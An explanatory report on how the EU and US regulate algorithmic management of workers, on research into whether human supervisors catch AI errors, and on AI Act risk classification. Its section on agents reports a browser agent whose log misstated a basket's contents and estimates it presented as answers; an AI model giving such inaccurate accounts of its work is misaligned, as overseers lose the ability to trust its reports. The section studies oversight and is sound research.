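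Workers receive a concise version by their first working day, before changes that affect their working conditions, and whenever they ask. They can also request the full version, which their representatives receive before the platform starts using a system. Before the selection procedure begins, applicants receive information about the systems used in recruitment. Workers can transfer data such as their ratings to another platform.

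**Limits on data.** Platforms may not use these systems to process data about workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations, or to collect data when workers are neither working nor offering to work. Platforms also may not predict whether someone will join a union, or infer characteristics such as health or ethnic origin. A staffing app could time a picker's scans but could not search their messages for signs of a strike.

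At least every two years, platforms must evaluate, with workers' representatives, how individual automated decisions affect workers. This can reveal patterns that a single complaint would miss. Suppose 24 of 60 pickers in the cold store lost shifts (40%), compared with 30 of 300 elsewhere (10%). The picker with the faulty scanner sees only their own score, but the evaluation could show that the software penalises everyone who works in the cold. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a violation of workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions, which can include changing the system or stopping its use. Representatives receive the results, and workers can request them.

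Platforms need enough staff to oversee these decisions, with the competence, training and authority to override them. A platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise disadvantage these staff for doing their job. The AI Act requires similar competence and authority but contains no such protection, so a warehouse team leader who restores a picker's shifts against management's wishes is less protected than someone who does the same at a platform.

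**Decisions reserved for people.** Under the Directive, only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or make any other decision that does equivalent harm. Whether losing two shifts a week counts as equivalent harm is debatable. The Directive does not specify how carefully the person must consider the case, but the platform must give reasons that the worker can contest.

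**Explanation and review.** Workers can ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and discuss it with a contact person who has the training and authority for this role. For the most serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must provide written reasons by the time the decision takes effect. According to Equinet (2024), the network of European equality bodies, workers can request a review, and if the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it or, if it can't, offer adequate compensation. The picker can't get last week's shifts back, but could recover the lost pay this way.

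### Which countries met the deadline

Member states had to write the Directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to an EUobserver count reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), by the Hungarian news site 444. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the Directive.

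Germany was one of eight countries that had not published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). The Commission can now take legal action against the governments that are late. In 2025 the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for delays with the whistleblower directive. Until Germany passes a national law, a courier in Berlin generally cannot enforce the new rights against a private platform, because a directive on its own binds only the state.

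The four countries' laws may differ in strength. ERR News' *How will the incoming platform work law affect workers' security?* reported that Estonia planned to do the minimum, although its economy minister said platforms would have to justify blocking an account. Poland's draft goes further than the Directive requires. Legal 500 describes a procedure in which labour inspectors can reclassify someone as an employee. In Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), the trade-union researcher Silvia Rainone does not find the delays dramatic, but sees a serious risk that Czechia will use the reform to weaken labour law in other sectors.

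### Works councils and collective agreements

A picker who complains alone does so after a score has harmed them, and can dispute only that week's score. Workers' representatives can negotiate the scoring rules before any harm occurs.

German law gives them unusual power to do this through works councils, which employees elect at their workplace. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. German courts apply this to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. The same section also requires agreement on how working hours are spread over the week. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides.

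The warehouse's works council could therefore refuse the shift software until the employer agreed to exclude cold-store data, or not to cut anyone's shifts because of a single week's score. In a country that requires employers only to inform or consult workers' representatives, the representatives can object, but the employer can usually go ahead anyway.

Works councils also need to understand what they are negotiating about. Since 2021, German law has treated an expert as necessary whenever a works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The employer pays, but it and the works council must still agree on the expert and the fee. The Platform Work Directive lets workers' representatives consult an expert of their choice when they need one. If the platform has more than 250 workers in the country, it must cover the expert's reasonable costs.

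The main limit is coverage, because German employees have a works council only if they elect one, and fewer than half of private-sector employees have done so.

*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, an opinion article in Social Europe, cites an experiment by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in three German manufacturing firms. Workers, managers and works councils produced technology designs that were judged to improve jobs while keeping the productivity gains. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from only three firms and is based on judgments about designs rather than years of use.

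Europe's main employers' organisations and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) signed a framework agreement on digitalisation in June 2020. It commits them to the principle that humans remain in control of AI. Under the agreement, when employers use AI to recruit, evaluate or dismiss people, workers should receive information and be able to request human intervention or contest the decision. However, the signatories left implementation to their national members, so the picker can't take an employer to court for breaching the agreement unless national law or a collective agreement has adopted its terms.

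### Parliament's request for a general law

In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose a law that would give all workers rights similar to those of platform workers. According to its resolution, digital platforms were the first to use algorithmic management widely, but it has since spread across the labour market. Computer systems now monitor the performance of 26.5% of EU workers and allocate tasks to 27.4%.

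Employers would have to explain any decision that an algorithm made or substantially influenced and that affected essential aspects of the job, such as task allocation, evaluation, working time or pay. Workers could request a review and receive compensation if the decision had infringed their rights. Only a person could hire or dismiss someone, change their pay or discipline them. Employers would have to consult workers' representatives before introducing or updating systems that directly affect matters such as pay or working time. Labour inspectors would monitor compliance.

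Parliament cannot propose EU laws itself, so the next step is up to the Commission, which included algorithmic management in its plans for a Quality Jobs Act. It consulted unions and employers in two rounds, the second running from July to 28 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026). It promised a proposal by the end of the year. The building workers' federation EFBWW reports that 800 workers rallied in Brussels on 1 December, ahead of the proposal's publication. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* notes that the Commission had not confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several separate laws. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on the text, so new rights are unlikely to help any picker for years.

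### American states and the International Labour Organization

The United States has no general federal law of this kind, but some states have rules that suit the picker well. Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to give workers a written description of any quota they must meet. A worker who believes a quota caused a safety violation or made them miss a break can request 90 days of their own work-speed data. Employers may not enforce quotas that prevent workers from taking breaks or using the toilet. These rules apply whether or not the employer uses AI, so it doesn't matter whether a scoring formula counts as AI.

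Workers' rights vary greatly between US states. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to notify workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, and has prohibited uses that discriminate. In California, privacy rules that apply from January 2027 will require many larger businesses to give notice before technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in important employment decisions. Workers will also be able to ask how the technology produced its result. But in October 2025 California's governor vetoed a broader bill that would have required human review of automated discipline and dismissal. Colorado legislators passed a general law on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed its start the following year.

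The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, has worked on a global standard for platform work. In June 2025, delegates of governments, employers and workers chose to pursue a binding convention and a non-binding recommendation, and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. The 2025 text included duties to inform workers about automated systems and to provide explanations and human review of important decisions. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and this one covers platform workers, so it would not help a picker the warehouse employs directly.

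### Is existing law enough?

Employers' organisations generally consider existing European law sufficient. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a European Parliament research service briefing, reports that the employers' federation BusinessEurope warns against excessive regulation that could harm competitiveness or undermine negotiations between employers and unions. The timing of the proposal supports the employers' case, because the AI Act's duties for workplace systems have not started. Nobody knows yet how well they will work, and a new law could duplicate them. Small companies would find it hardest to comply with another set of rules. But not all employers oppose the Commission's approach. A representative of the Polish federation Lewiatan, quoted by Otto in *Pracodawcy ostrzegają przed rewolucją w podwykonawstwie*, called the Commission's initial description of AI's opportunities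 and risks at work balanced.

The unions want binding rules for all sectors. In a statement published by industriAll Europe, the ETUC argues that the non-legislative measures the Commission has often listed as options will not bring the necessary change. Social Europe argues more broadly that privacy law was not designed to protect working conditions. An employer can process every scan lawfully and still set a pace that exhausts people. When an employer buys software with built-in targets, matters that unions used to negotiate can also start to look like technical necessities.

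The law has a gap for decisions that are neither made with AI nor solely automated. Suppose the warehouse in the picker's case replaces its AI system with a spreadsheet that divides the target time by the picker's average time. A fixed formula written by people is generally not AI under the AI Act, so Articles 26 and 86 do not apply. If the team leader then looks at the result and really decides to cut the shifts, the decision is not solely automated, so the GDPR's right to an explanation probably does not apply either. The picker loses the same €224 a week. They can still obtain their scan times, but they have no general EU right to learn why they lost the shifts or to have the decision reconsidered.

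The unions are therefore right that existing EU law does not cover everyone these systems affect. National employment law and works councils fill part of the gap, to very different degrees. New rights alone may not change much. If fewer than half of workers know what technology their employer uses, many will not know that they have something to contest, and a picker on insecure shifts may hesitate to complain about the company that assigns those shifts. Parliament's proposal would protect workers against retaliation and give their representatives a right to request a review of the whole system, so the picker would not have to complain alone.

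## Do human supervisors catch AI errors?

Supervisors usually catch some AI errors and miss many. They also overrule correct outputs, which can increase the total number of errors. A picker who disputes a roster gains nothing from a human review if the reviewer always confirms the software's decision. Psychologists have studied how well people notice machine failures since the 1940s, and recent experiments have tested this with AI.

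### Radar operators, pilots and process plants

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They watched for two hours, and missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour.

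In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial process control, drew on such results in a paper called *Ironies of Automation*. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must watch for rare faults, which people do badly for more than about half an hour, and take over when the automation fails. Failures usually happen in unusual conditions that demand more skill than normal, but the operator's skills have faded because the machine does the everyday work. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which seldom need a person, may require the greatest investment in training.

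She also saw that if a computer makes a decision because it can weigh more information than a person, the person cannot check in real time whether the decision is correct, only whether it looks acceptable. The same problem applies directly to people supervising AI.

Research on automation bias followed in the 1990s, mostly with simulated cockpits. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises the two kinds of error this research distinguished. A person makes an error of *commission* by following wrong advice, and an error of *omission* by missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Linda Skitka and colleagues measured both in 1999 with students on a simulated flight task. Students without an automated aid responded to 97% of the events that needed action, while those with a usually reliable aid responded to only 59% of the events it failed to flag.

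At Langer and colleagues' 2025 seminar, Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg argued that many "new" problems of overseeing AI are not new. The main difference is that an error in hiring or lending often never becomes obvious, whereas an error in flying does when the plane leaves its course.

### Professionals who overrode a great deal

The largest of the workplace experiments comes from the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy to test whether they would correct an AI that discriminated (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

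First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. For the hiring scenario, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. For the lending scenario, they received money to invest and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models on this data to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. A "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

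Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some decided alone, some saw the fair model's grades and some saw the generic model's. The researchers told them that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the applicant they picked performed well.

They followed the AI's fair and discriminatory advice equally often, but didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI.

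The advice still changed who got the job or loan. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model, which also shifted choices against Italians. The fair model did not remove the nationality bias, partly because the professionals' own preferences still influenced their choices. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

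These professionals overrode the AI very often, so they were not approving its decisions as a formality, but they did not target its discriminatory decisions. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove good supervision any more than a low one does.

The payment also gave participants a reason to accept discriminatory advice. The generic hiring model predicted performance with 91% accuracy and the fair one with 85%, although the researchers had no separate data to test them on. In interviews with 13 of the participants, people said they saw their role as representing their employer's perspective, and put the company first when this conflicted with their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and for feedback on how their decisions had turned out.

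### Participants who followed almost exactly

A University of Washington experiment, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), produced a very different pattern. In it, 528 online volunteers in the United States screened résumés for 16 occupations. They were not recruiters, though many had some hiring experience. In each round they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were qualified, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was clearly unqualified, which let the researchers discard rounds in which a volunteer had not paid attention.

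The four qualified candidates had equally good work histories, so any difference in treatment had to come from the participants or from the AI. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. They took the "moderate" levels of bias from tests of real language models, and added "severe" versions that recommended candidates from only one group. For high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager, the results were:

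| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured White candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severely biased against them | 0% | 9% |

People treated the groups equally without AI, but with it they reproduced the AI's moderate bias almost exactly and corrected severe bias only slightly. Doubting the AI gave limited protection. Even people who rated its recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when a severely biased AI recommended the other candidates. Wilson and colleagues also had some participants first take a test of unconscious associations, similar to those in workplace bias training. This appeared to raise the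 selection of candidates who did not fit the racial stereotype for a job by up to 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

The experiment was a hard test of supervision. Each participant saw only one severely biased set of recommendations, which endorsed two of five candidates. Nobody could have recognised a pattern from one set, and no single recommendation was wrong because the candidates were equally good. A recruiter who saw the same tool endorse only White candidates for a month would be more likely to notice the bias, unless they saw each file in isolation.

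Different kinds of choices probably explain much of the difference from the JRC study. The German and Italian professionals in the JRC study saw applicants who differed in education, income and interview score, so they had their own grounds for disagreeing with the AI. The candidates in Washington's experiment were evenly matched, so the AI's recommendation could be decisive. Human supervision did not remove the AI's discrimination in either study.

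Both studies also show why it can be hard to define an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) uses fairness in hiring as its example. The provider may have built one interpretation of fairness into the system, while the employer or a court holds another. If they disagree on the correct outcome, it is hard to prove that the AI led a supervisor away from it.

### Supervisors with information of their own

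Supervision has worked better where the person knew something the system did not. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to score the risk in reports of child abuse or neglect, and call workers decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the software show some wrong scores. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a manager's approval. The workers had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score did not fit what they knew.

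This was an accident at a real workplace, not a randomised experiment, so its cause is less certain but its setting is more realistic. It suggests that the warehouse team leader would catch more wrong scores by walking the aisles than by looking at the dashboard for longer.

Further evidence from medicine is mixed. A meta-analysis cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found that wrong advice from clinical software made a wrong judgement 26% more likely. If doctors without the software misjudged 20 cases in 100, those with bad advice would misjudge about 25. In a randomised study cited by Bauer, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Good advice also prevents errors, so this figure does not show that they did worse with AI than without it.

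In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pooled the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. They tended to do better than either alone on tasks where people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone on tasks where the AI outperformed people.

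### When overrides add errors

Competent supervisors can make results worse by overriding correct decisions. Suppose a system makes 5,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 200 wrong. Supervisors review all 5,000 and correct 40% of the errors, which is 80, leaving 120. But they also wrongly override 3% of the 4,800 correct decisions, which adds 144 errors. The total rises from 200 errors to 264.

A 3% rate of wrong overrides sounds harmless, but there are 24 correct decisions for every wrong one. The supervisors made 224 overrides in total and were right in only 80 of them, or 36%. With yes-or-no decisions, supervision reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. In general, it helps if:

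share of errors caught × number of errors > share of correct outputs overridden × number of correct outputs

In the example, supervisors would do more good than harm if they caught more than 72% of the errors, or if they wrongly overrode fewer than 1.7% of the correct decisions. Even without improving, they would do more good than harm if the system were wrong in more than about 7% of cases.

| Change to the example | Errors by the system | Corrected | Added | Errors left |
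|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 80 | 144 | 264 |
| Supervisors catch 80% of errors | 200 | 160 | 144 | 184 |
| They wrongly override only 1% | 200 | 80 | 48 | 168 |
| The system is worse | 500 | 200 | 135 | 435 |
| The system is better | 100 | 40 | 147 | 207 |
| Supervisors see only the 500 least certain decisions, which include 120 of the errors | 200 | 48 | 11 | 163 |

The last row is probably the most useful to an employer. The supervisors are no more skilled than before, but nearly a quarter of the decisions they see are wrong, so their doubts are more often justified. This works only if the system is least certain where it is most often wrong. The supervisors would also never see the other 80 errors, which could include some of the worst.

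The calculation counts every error equally, which may be unreasonable. If the system's errors are unlawful dismissals and the supervisors' errors are needless second interviews, 264 errors may be better than 200. In the original example, supervision would be worthwhile if the average error it removed did more than 1.8 times as much harm as the average error it added (144 ÷ 80). Gaube and colleagues similarly hold that good oversight must also reduce the risks that human intervention introduces.

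### Conditions that change performance

People catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools, a task much like screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. The supervisors in the calculation would therefore probably catch less than 40% of the errors if the system improved, so the row for the better system may be too optimistic. Airports add images of fake weapons to screeners' displays to keep targets from becoming too rare.

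The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Stuck on Suggestions* notes conflicting results and suggests that the effect depends on the task or context. In a 2024 experiment by Emely Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in images, then could revise their estimates after seeing an AI's. AI improved their performance overall, but in 7% of cases they abandoned a correct estimate after seeing wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the consequences worse. These findings do not show that hurry is harmless for other workers, because the experts had formed a view before they saw the advice, and a recruiter with 18 seconds per file may not.

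According to research summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people are also especially likely to skip independent checks of automated advice when they have a lot to think about. An operator dealing with three stuck trucks has more reason to accept a suggested restart without looking at the camera, and is less able to notice a problem with it.

Years in the job alone do not seem to help much. Hiring experience made no detectable difference in the Washington experiment. Experience of the system failing may help more. In 2008 J. Elin Bahner and colleagues trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Students who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than students who had only been told that it could fail, but some of them still followed a wrong diagnosis.

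How supervisors work also depends on what they are held accountable for. In another flight simulation, published in 2000, Skitka and colleagues told students that they would have to justify part of their performance afterwards. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for other aspects of the task did not have this benefit. Holding a recruiter accountable for the number of files closed makes wrong rejections more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, likewise reports that the strength and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface.

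Employers can also require supervisors to make their own decision before they see the AI's advice. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when they work in this order. But the supervisor then does the whole task, so the employer loses most of the time savings it bought the system for.

### Supervising AI as a job

In their grading workshops, Faas and colleagues also asked what supervision is like for the supervisor. All 12 participants had marked students' work before, and the researchers told them that university rules required a human to look for errors.

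Participants wanted to re-mark every test partly because the answers looked like an ordinary pile of exams, and one said they fell back into old habits. They also knew too little about the AI to tell where to look for errors.

Participants described themselves as frustrated, stressed, confused, bored or tired, and some felt useless. One concentrated on tests with full marks because that seemed the most efficient way to find mistakes, but felt bad because every correction took points away from a student. Another looked for students whom the AI had wrongly failed, a purpose they valued, and had a better experience than the rest of the group.

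The groups then designed their own screens. Some suggested ways to make the work less monotonous, such as sorting answers into unusual and borderline cases, or sharing odd ones with colleagues on a "Board of Shame". Two groups removed the button for accepting each grade, so that nobody would feel obliged to mark every test again. Others wanted the AI to appear as a colleague or a dancing penguin. Faas and colleagues warn that a human-like AI could make the work more pleasant but also increase bias.

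They connect these wishes to SMART, a model from organisational psychology in which good work is stimulating, lets people master it, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. Supervision can easily fail on all five. But the workshops involved 12 people aged 20 to 32 who each did the task for 20 minutes, so the workshops cannot show what happens after a year.

The best evidence on long-term effects comes from other jobs. Vigilance research has found that watching for rare events is mentally demanding and stressful, even though it looks easy. Occupational health researchers call the combination of high demands and little control over one's work *job strain*. In 2012 Mika Kivimäki and colleagues combined data on nearly 200,000 people from 13 European studies and found that those with job strain had a 23% higher risk of coronary heart disease. None of these studies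 isolated people who supervise AI, and people with strained jobs may differ from others in ways the researchers could not fully correct for. The finding is still relevant to a control-room operator who must respond to every alert but cannot change the number of trucks, the alert settings or the timing of breaks.

Bainbridge's warning about skills has some direct support from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the introduction and 22.4% in the months after it. The doctors were not randomly assigned, and changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

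Some skills fade more than others when people rely on automation. When Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator in 2014, the pilots could still handle the controls well without automation. They had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation normally handled, such as keeping track of the plane's position and recognising failed instruments. The equivalent loss for a recruiter would be the ability to judge a candidate without a score, which supervision requires. An employer could protect that ability by having recruiters regularly assess some files without AI.

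### Agents that carry out long tasks

An *AI agent* plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, often using other software. An agent in the warehouse might rebuild next month's roster instead of scoring pickers. It would read the scores, check who is on leave, message pickers about swaps and book temporary staff. The supervisor has to judge hundreds of connected steps, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

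Software developers were among the first to supervise AI agents every day. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They restricted it in advance, for example by listing things it must never delete, agreed on a plan with it, split the job into small pieces, and reviewed the result.

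That review could be harder than checking a colleague's work, because the developers had not written the code and understood it only superficially. There was also a lot of it, and each correction could change other parts, so they felt they had to reread everything. One developer approved every line, while others let agents run freely on prototypes. Many took shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers treated a sensible plan as evidence of what the agent had done, and passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

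Agents do not always follow their plans, and their reports of their own work can be wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes a study in which 12 technology workers used an agent that operates a web browser. When one participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes, the agent's log listed three items in the basket. The participant believed the log, but the basket contained only two. In another task, participants asked the agent how much an annual aquarium pass would save a family. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer. Even with a person supervising, 16 of the 31 completed attempts at the three set tasks ended with a wrong result.

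A follow-up study asked 12 people whether the agent's answers to finished tasks were correct. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they had a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A supervisor who reads a record of steps can therefore find the method sound and miss a mistake in how the agent carried it out.

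People with the flowchart accepted 92% of the right answers and wrongly doubted the rest. By the same override calculation, if every doubt led to a correction or a new error, review at those rates would reduce errors only if the agent was wrong in more than about 18% of tasks. People with the checklist accepted every right answer, so their review could only help. The numbers are tiny and the tasks differed between the designs, but the contrast suggests that how a company presents an agent's work can determine whether supervision is worthwhile.

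The same paper also cites studies of several systems in which people and agents together did better than agents alone. People could take over the browser when the agent got stuck and tell it preferences it could not have known. Agents have improved considerably since these experiments, so the error rates reported then are out of date. But more capable agents also take on longer tasks, which leave more to check, and their rarer errors may be harder to notice.

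For the roster, a supervisor can realistically control or check a few things, but cannot follow every step as it happens. Before the agent starts, they can limit which records it may change and how much it may spend. They can also approve the plan and require the agent to wait for permission before it does anything irreversible, such as messaging 50 pickers. Afterwards, they can compare the roster with the leave calendar and the staffing agency's own booking confirmation, which are better evidence than the agent's summary.

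Article 14 of the AI Act would apply because such an agent allocates work, but it fits this situation poorly. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that Article 14 assumes people can understand a system's behaviour in real time and can stop or reverse it. Agents may be too fast and too numerous for this. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has anticipated the events that should trigger it. Reversal requires a safe state to return to, which may not exist. If the supervisor stops the roster agent halfway, 25 pickers have new shifts, 25 still have their old ones, and some have already arranged childcare.

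A failure may also have no single output for a supervisor to override. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude chose sensible products, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to staff who asked for them. A single discount is a normal business decision, and the loss became clear only over the month. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices but lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal.

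Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Act places much heavier duties on providers than on employers. They interpret it as giving employers no clear duty to carry out the provider's oversight measures. This is disputable, because Article 26 requires employers to use a high-risk system according to its instructions. A provider that builds on another company's model, such as a maker of recruitment software, may also know too little about that model to explain how the agent behaves.

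Article 14 is still of some use for agents. A provider could comply partly by building in spending limits and compulsory approvals, which would make supervising agents more like supervising the warehouse trucks. But every compulsory approval makes the agent slower and less independent, and speed and independence are a large part of what the employer is paying for. If the agent asks for permission 200 times an hour, its supervisor again has 18 seconds per decision.

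## How is AI software for managing workers assessed before it is sold?

The AI Act lets a provider count human oversight among the measures that make its software safe enough to sell, so the evidence that supervisors miss many errors matters before a sale as well as after it. From 2 December 2027, the provider of the picking software must decide whether the software is high-risk under the Act, reduce its risks, document the evidence, check that evidence against the law and register the product, but no outside body has to approve the result.

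### Which functions make the software high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, and point 4 covers work. Part (a) concerns recruitment, such as filtering applications and evaluating candidates. Part (b) concerns existing workers. It covers AI used to make decisions about their terms of work, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and to monitor or evaluate performance and behaviour.

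The most detailed guide to these categories is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it published for consultation in May. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), from 12 November, still cites them as a draft. Applied to the warehouse, they suggest these answers:

| What the software does | High-risk? | Reason |
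|---|---|---|
| Scores each picker every week | Yes | It evaluates performance |
| Cuts the shifts of pickers who score below 70 | Yes | It affects working time and pay |
| Gives the next item to the nearest free picker | No | Location is a neutral criterion |
| Gives the easiest items to pickers with high scores | Yes | It allocates tasks by individual behaviour |
| Moves a lunch break within a shift | No | This is an everyday matter if total break time stays the same |

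Cutting shifts counts even if the team leader formally decides, provided the team leader relies significantly on the software.

A provider can't avoid the rules by selling the score and the shift planner as separate modules. If linked AI systems, including AI agents that coordinate, together materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission treats them as one system. The tool that picks the nearest worker would stay outside the high-risk category only if it were separable and did not feed into the score.

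Classification depends on the provider's intended use for the software, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. For example, the European Commission would consider a general AI assistant sold "for every task in your business" high-risk if people could foreseeably use it to rate staff and the company did not consistently exclude that use. Forbidding it in the terms of service would not change the classification if the sales brochure showed a manager rating staff with the assistant.

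### Why the scoring software cannot use the exemption

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that Annex III would otherwise cover, because they do not materially influence decisions. A system needs to meet only one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding a time for a job interview.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a report.
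- It detects patterns in past decisions, as a tool that audits anonymised hiring records for bias does.
- It prepares for an assessment without making one, for example by looking up the rules that apply to a case.

The scoring software meets none of the conditions. The Commission reads them narrowly and does not regard scoring or ranking people as a narrow procedural task. Evaluating a particular person is also more than a preparatory task.

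Even if the software met one of the conditions for exemption, it would not qualify, because a system in Annex III that profiles people is always high-risk. The picking software profiles pickers when it automatically judges each picker's performance from their scans. Grouping people by age or height without drawing conclusions about them is not necessarily profiling.

The same rule can apply to tools that monitor supervisors. The Commission gives the example of a system that looks for unusual hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters who made them. Although the system detects patterns, it is high-risk because it also profiles the recruiters. AI that rates team leaders by how often they override a high-risk system's scores would probably be high-risk too.

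In the Commission's view, adding a human reviewer does not change a system's classification, because human involvement does not alter the system's purpose. It can only help to show that the system's task is procedural or preparatory, or that the system merely improves finished work. A system that scores workers is therefore classified the same way whether or not a team leader can overturn its scores. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that gives job applicants a risk rating is high-risk. A person formally reviews the applications, but recruiters may drop applicants with a high rating before anyone opens their files.

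A tool that detects patterns may influence a finished assessment only after "proper" human review, which the Commission interprets as meaningful and comprehensive. A reviewer who has no power to overturn the tool's output is very unlikely to meet that standard.

A provider that relies on the exemption must document which condition applies and why the system does not profile anyone, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). Authorities can ask to see this reasoning. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, a requirement that the EU simplified but kept in the Digital Omnibus.

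### Reducing the risks

Once the provider has classified the software as high-risk, the software must meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which Punzi and colleagues describe as the core of the conformity assessment. These requirements cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logs, information for employers, human oversight, accuracy and security.

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in foreseeable misuse. The provider must first eliminate or reduce these risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks that remain, and give the employer information and, where appropriate, training. Human oversight is usually one of these controls, so a provider should not leave team leaders to catch a fault that it could reasonably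 have removed.

Suppose the provider tests the software on 1,000 weekly scores and finds that faulty scanners wrongly push 40 of them below 70. The provider changes the software to ignore gaps during which a scanner reported an error, which prevents 28 of the 40 mistakes. To catch the other 12, it has the software withhold every score below 70 until a team leader has seen the times of the long gaps and confirmed or corrected the score. In a test, team leaders correct 7 of the 12, so 5 wrong scores remain.

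The provider sets the limit that determines whether 5 wrong scores in 1,000 is acceptable. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from two European standards organisations, requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the acceptable levels. The software would pass if this provider allowed 8 wrong scores in 1,000 but fail if it allowed only 4.

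The result also depends on supervision. Without it, 12 wrong scores would remain, which is above the provider's own limit of 8, so the software passes only if team leaders correct at least 4 of them. If team leaders in a busy warehouse correct only 3, the software no longer meets the standard that justified its sale.

### Human oversight in the technical documentation

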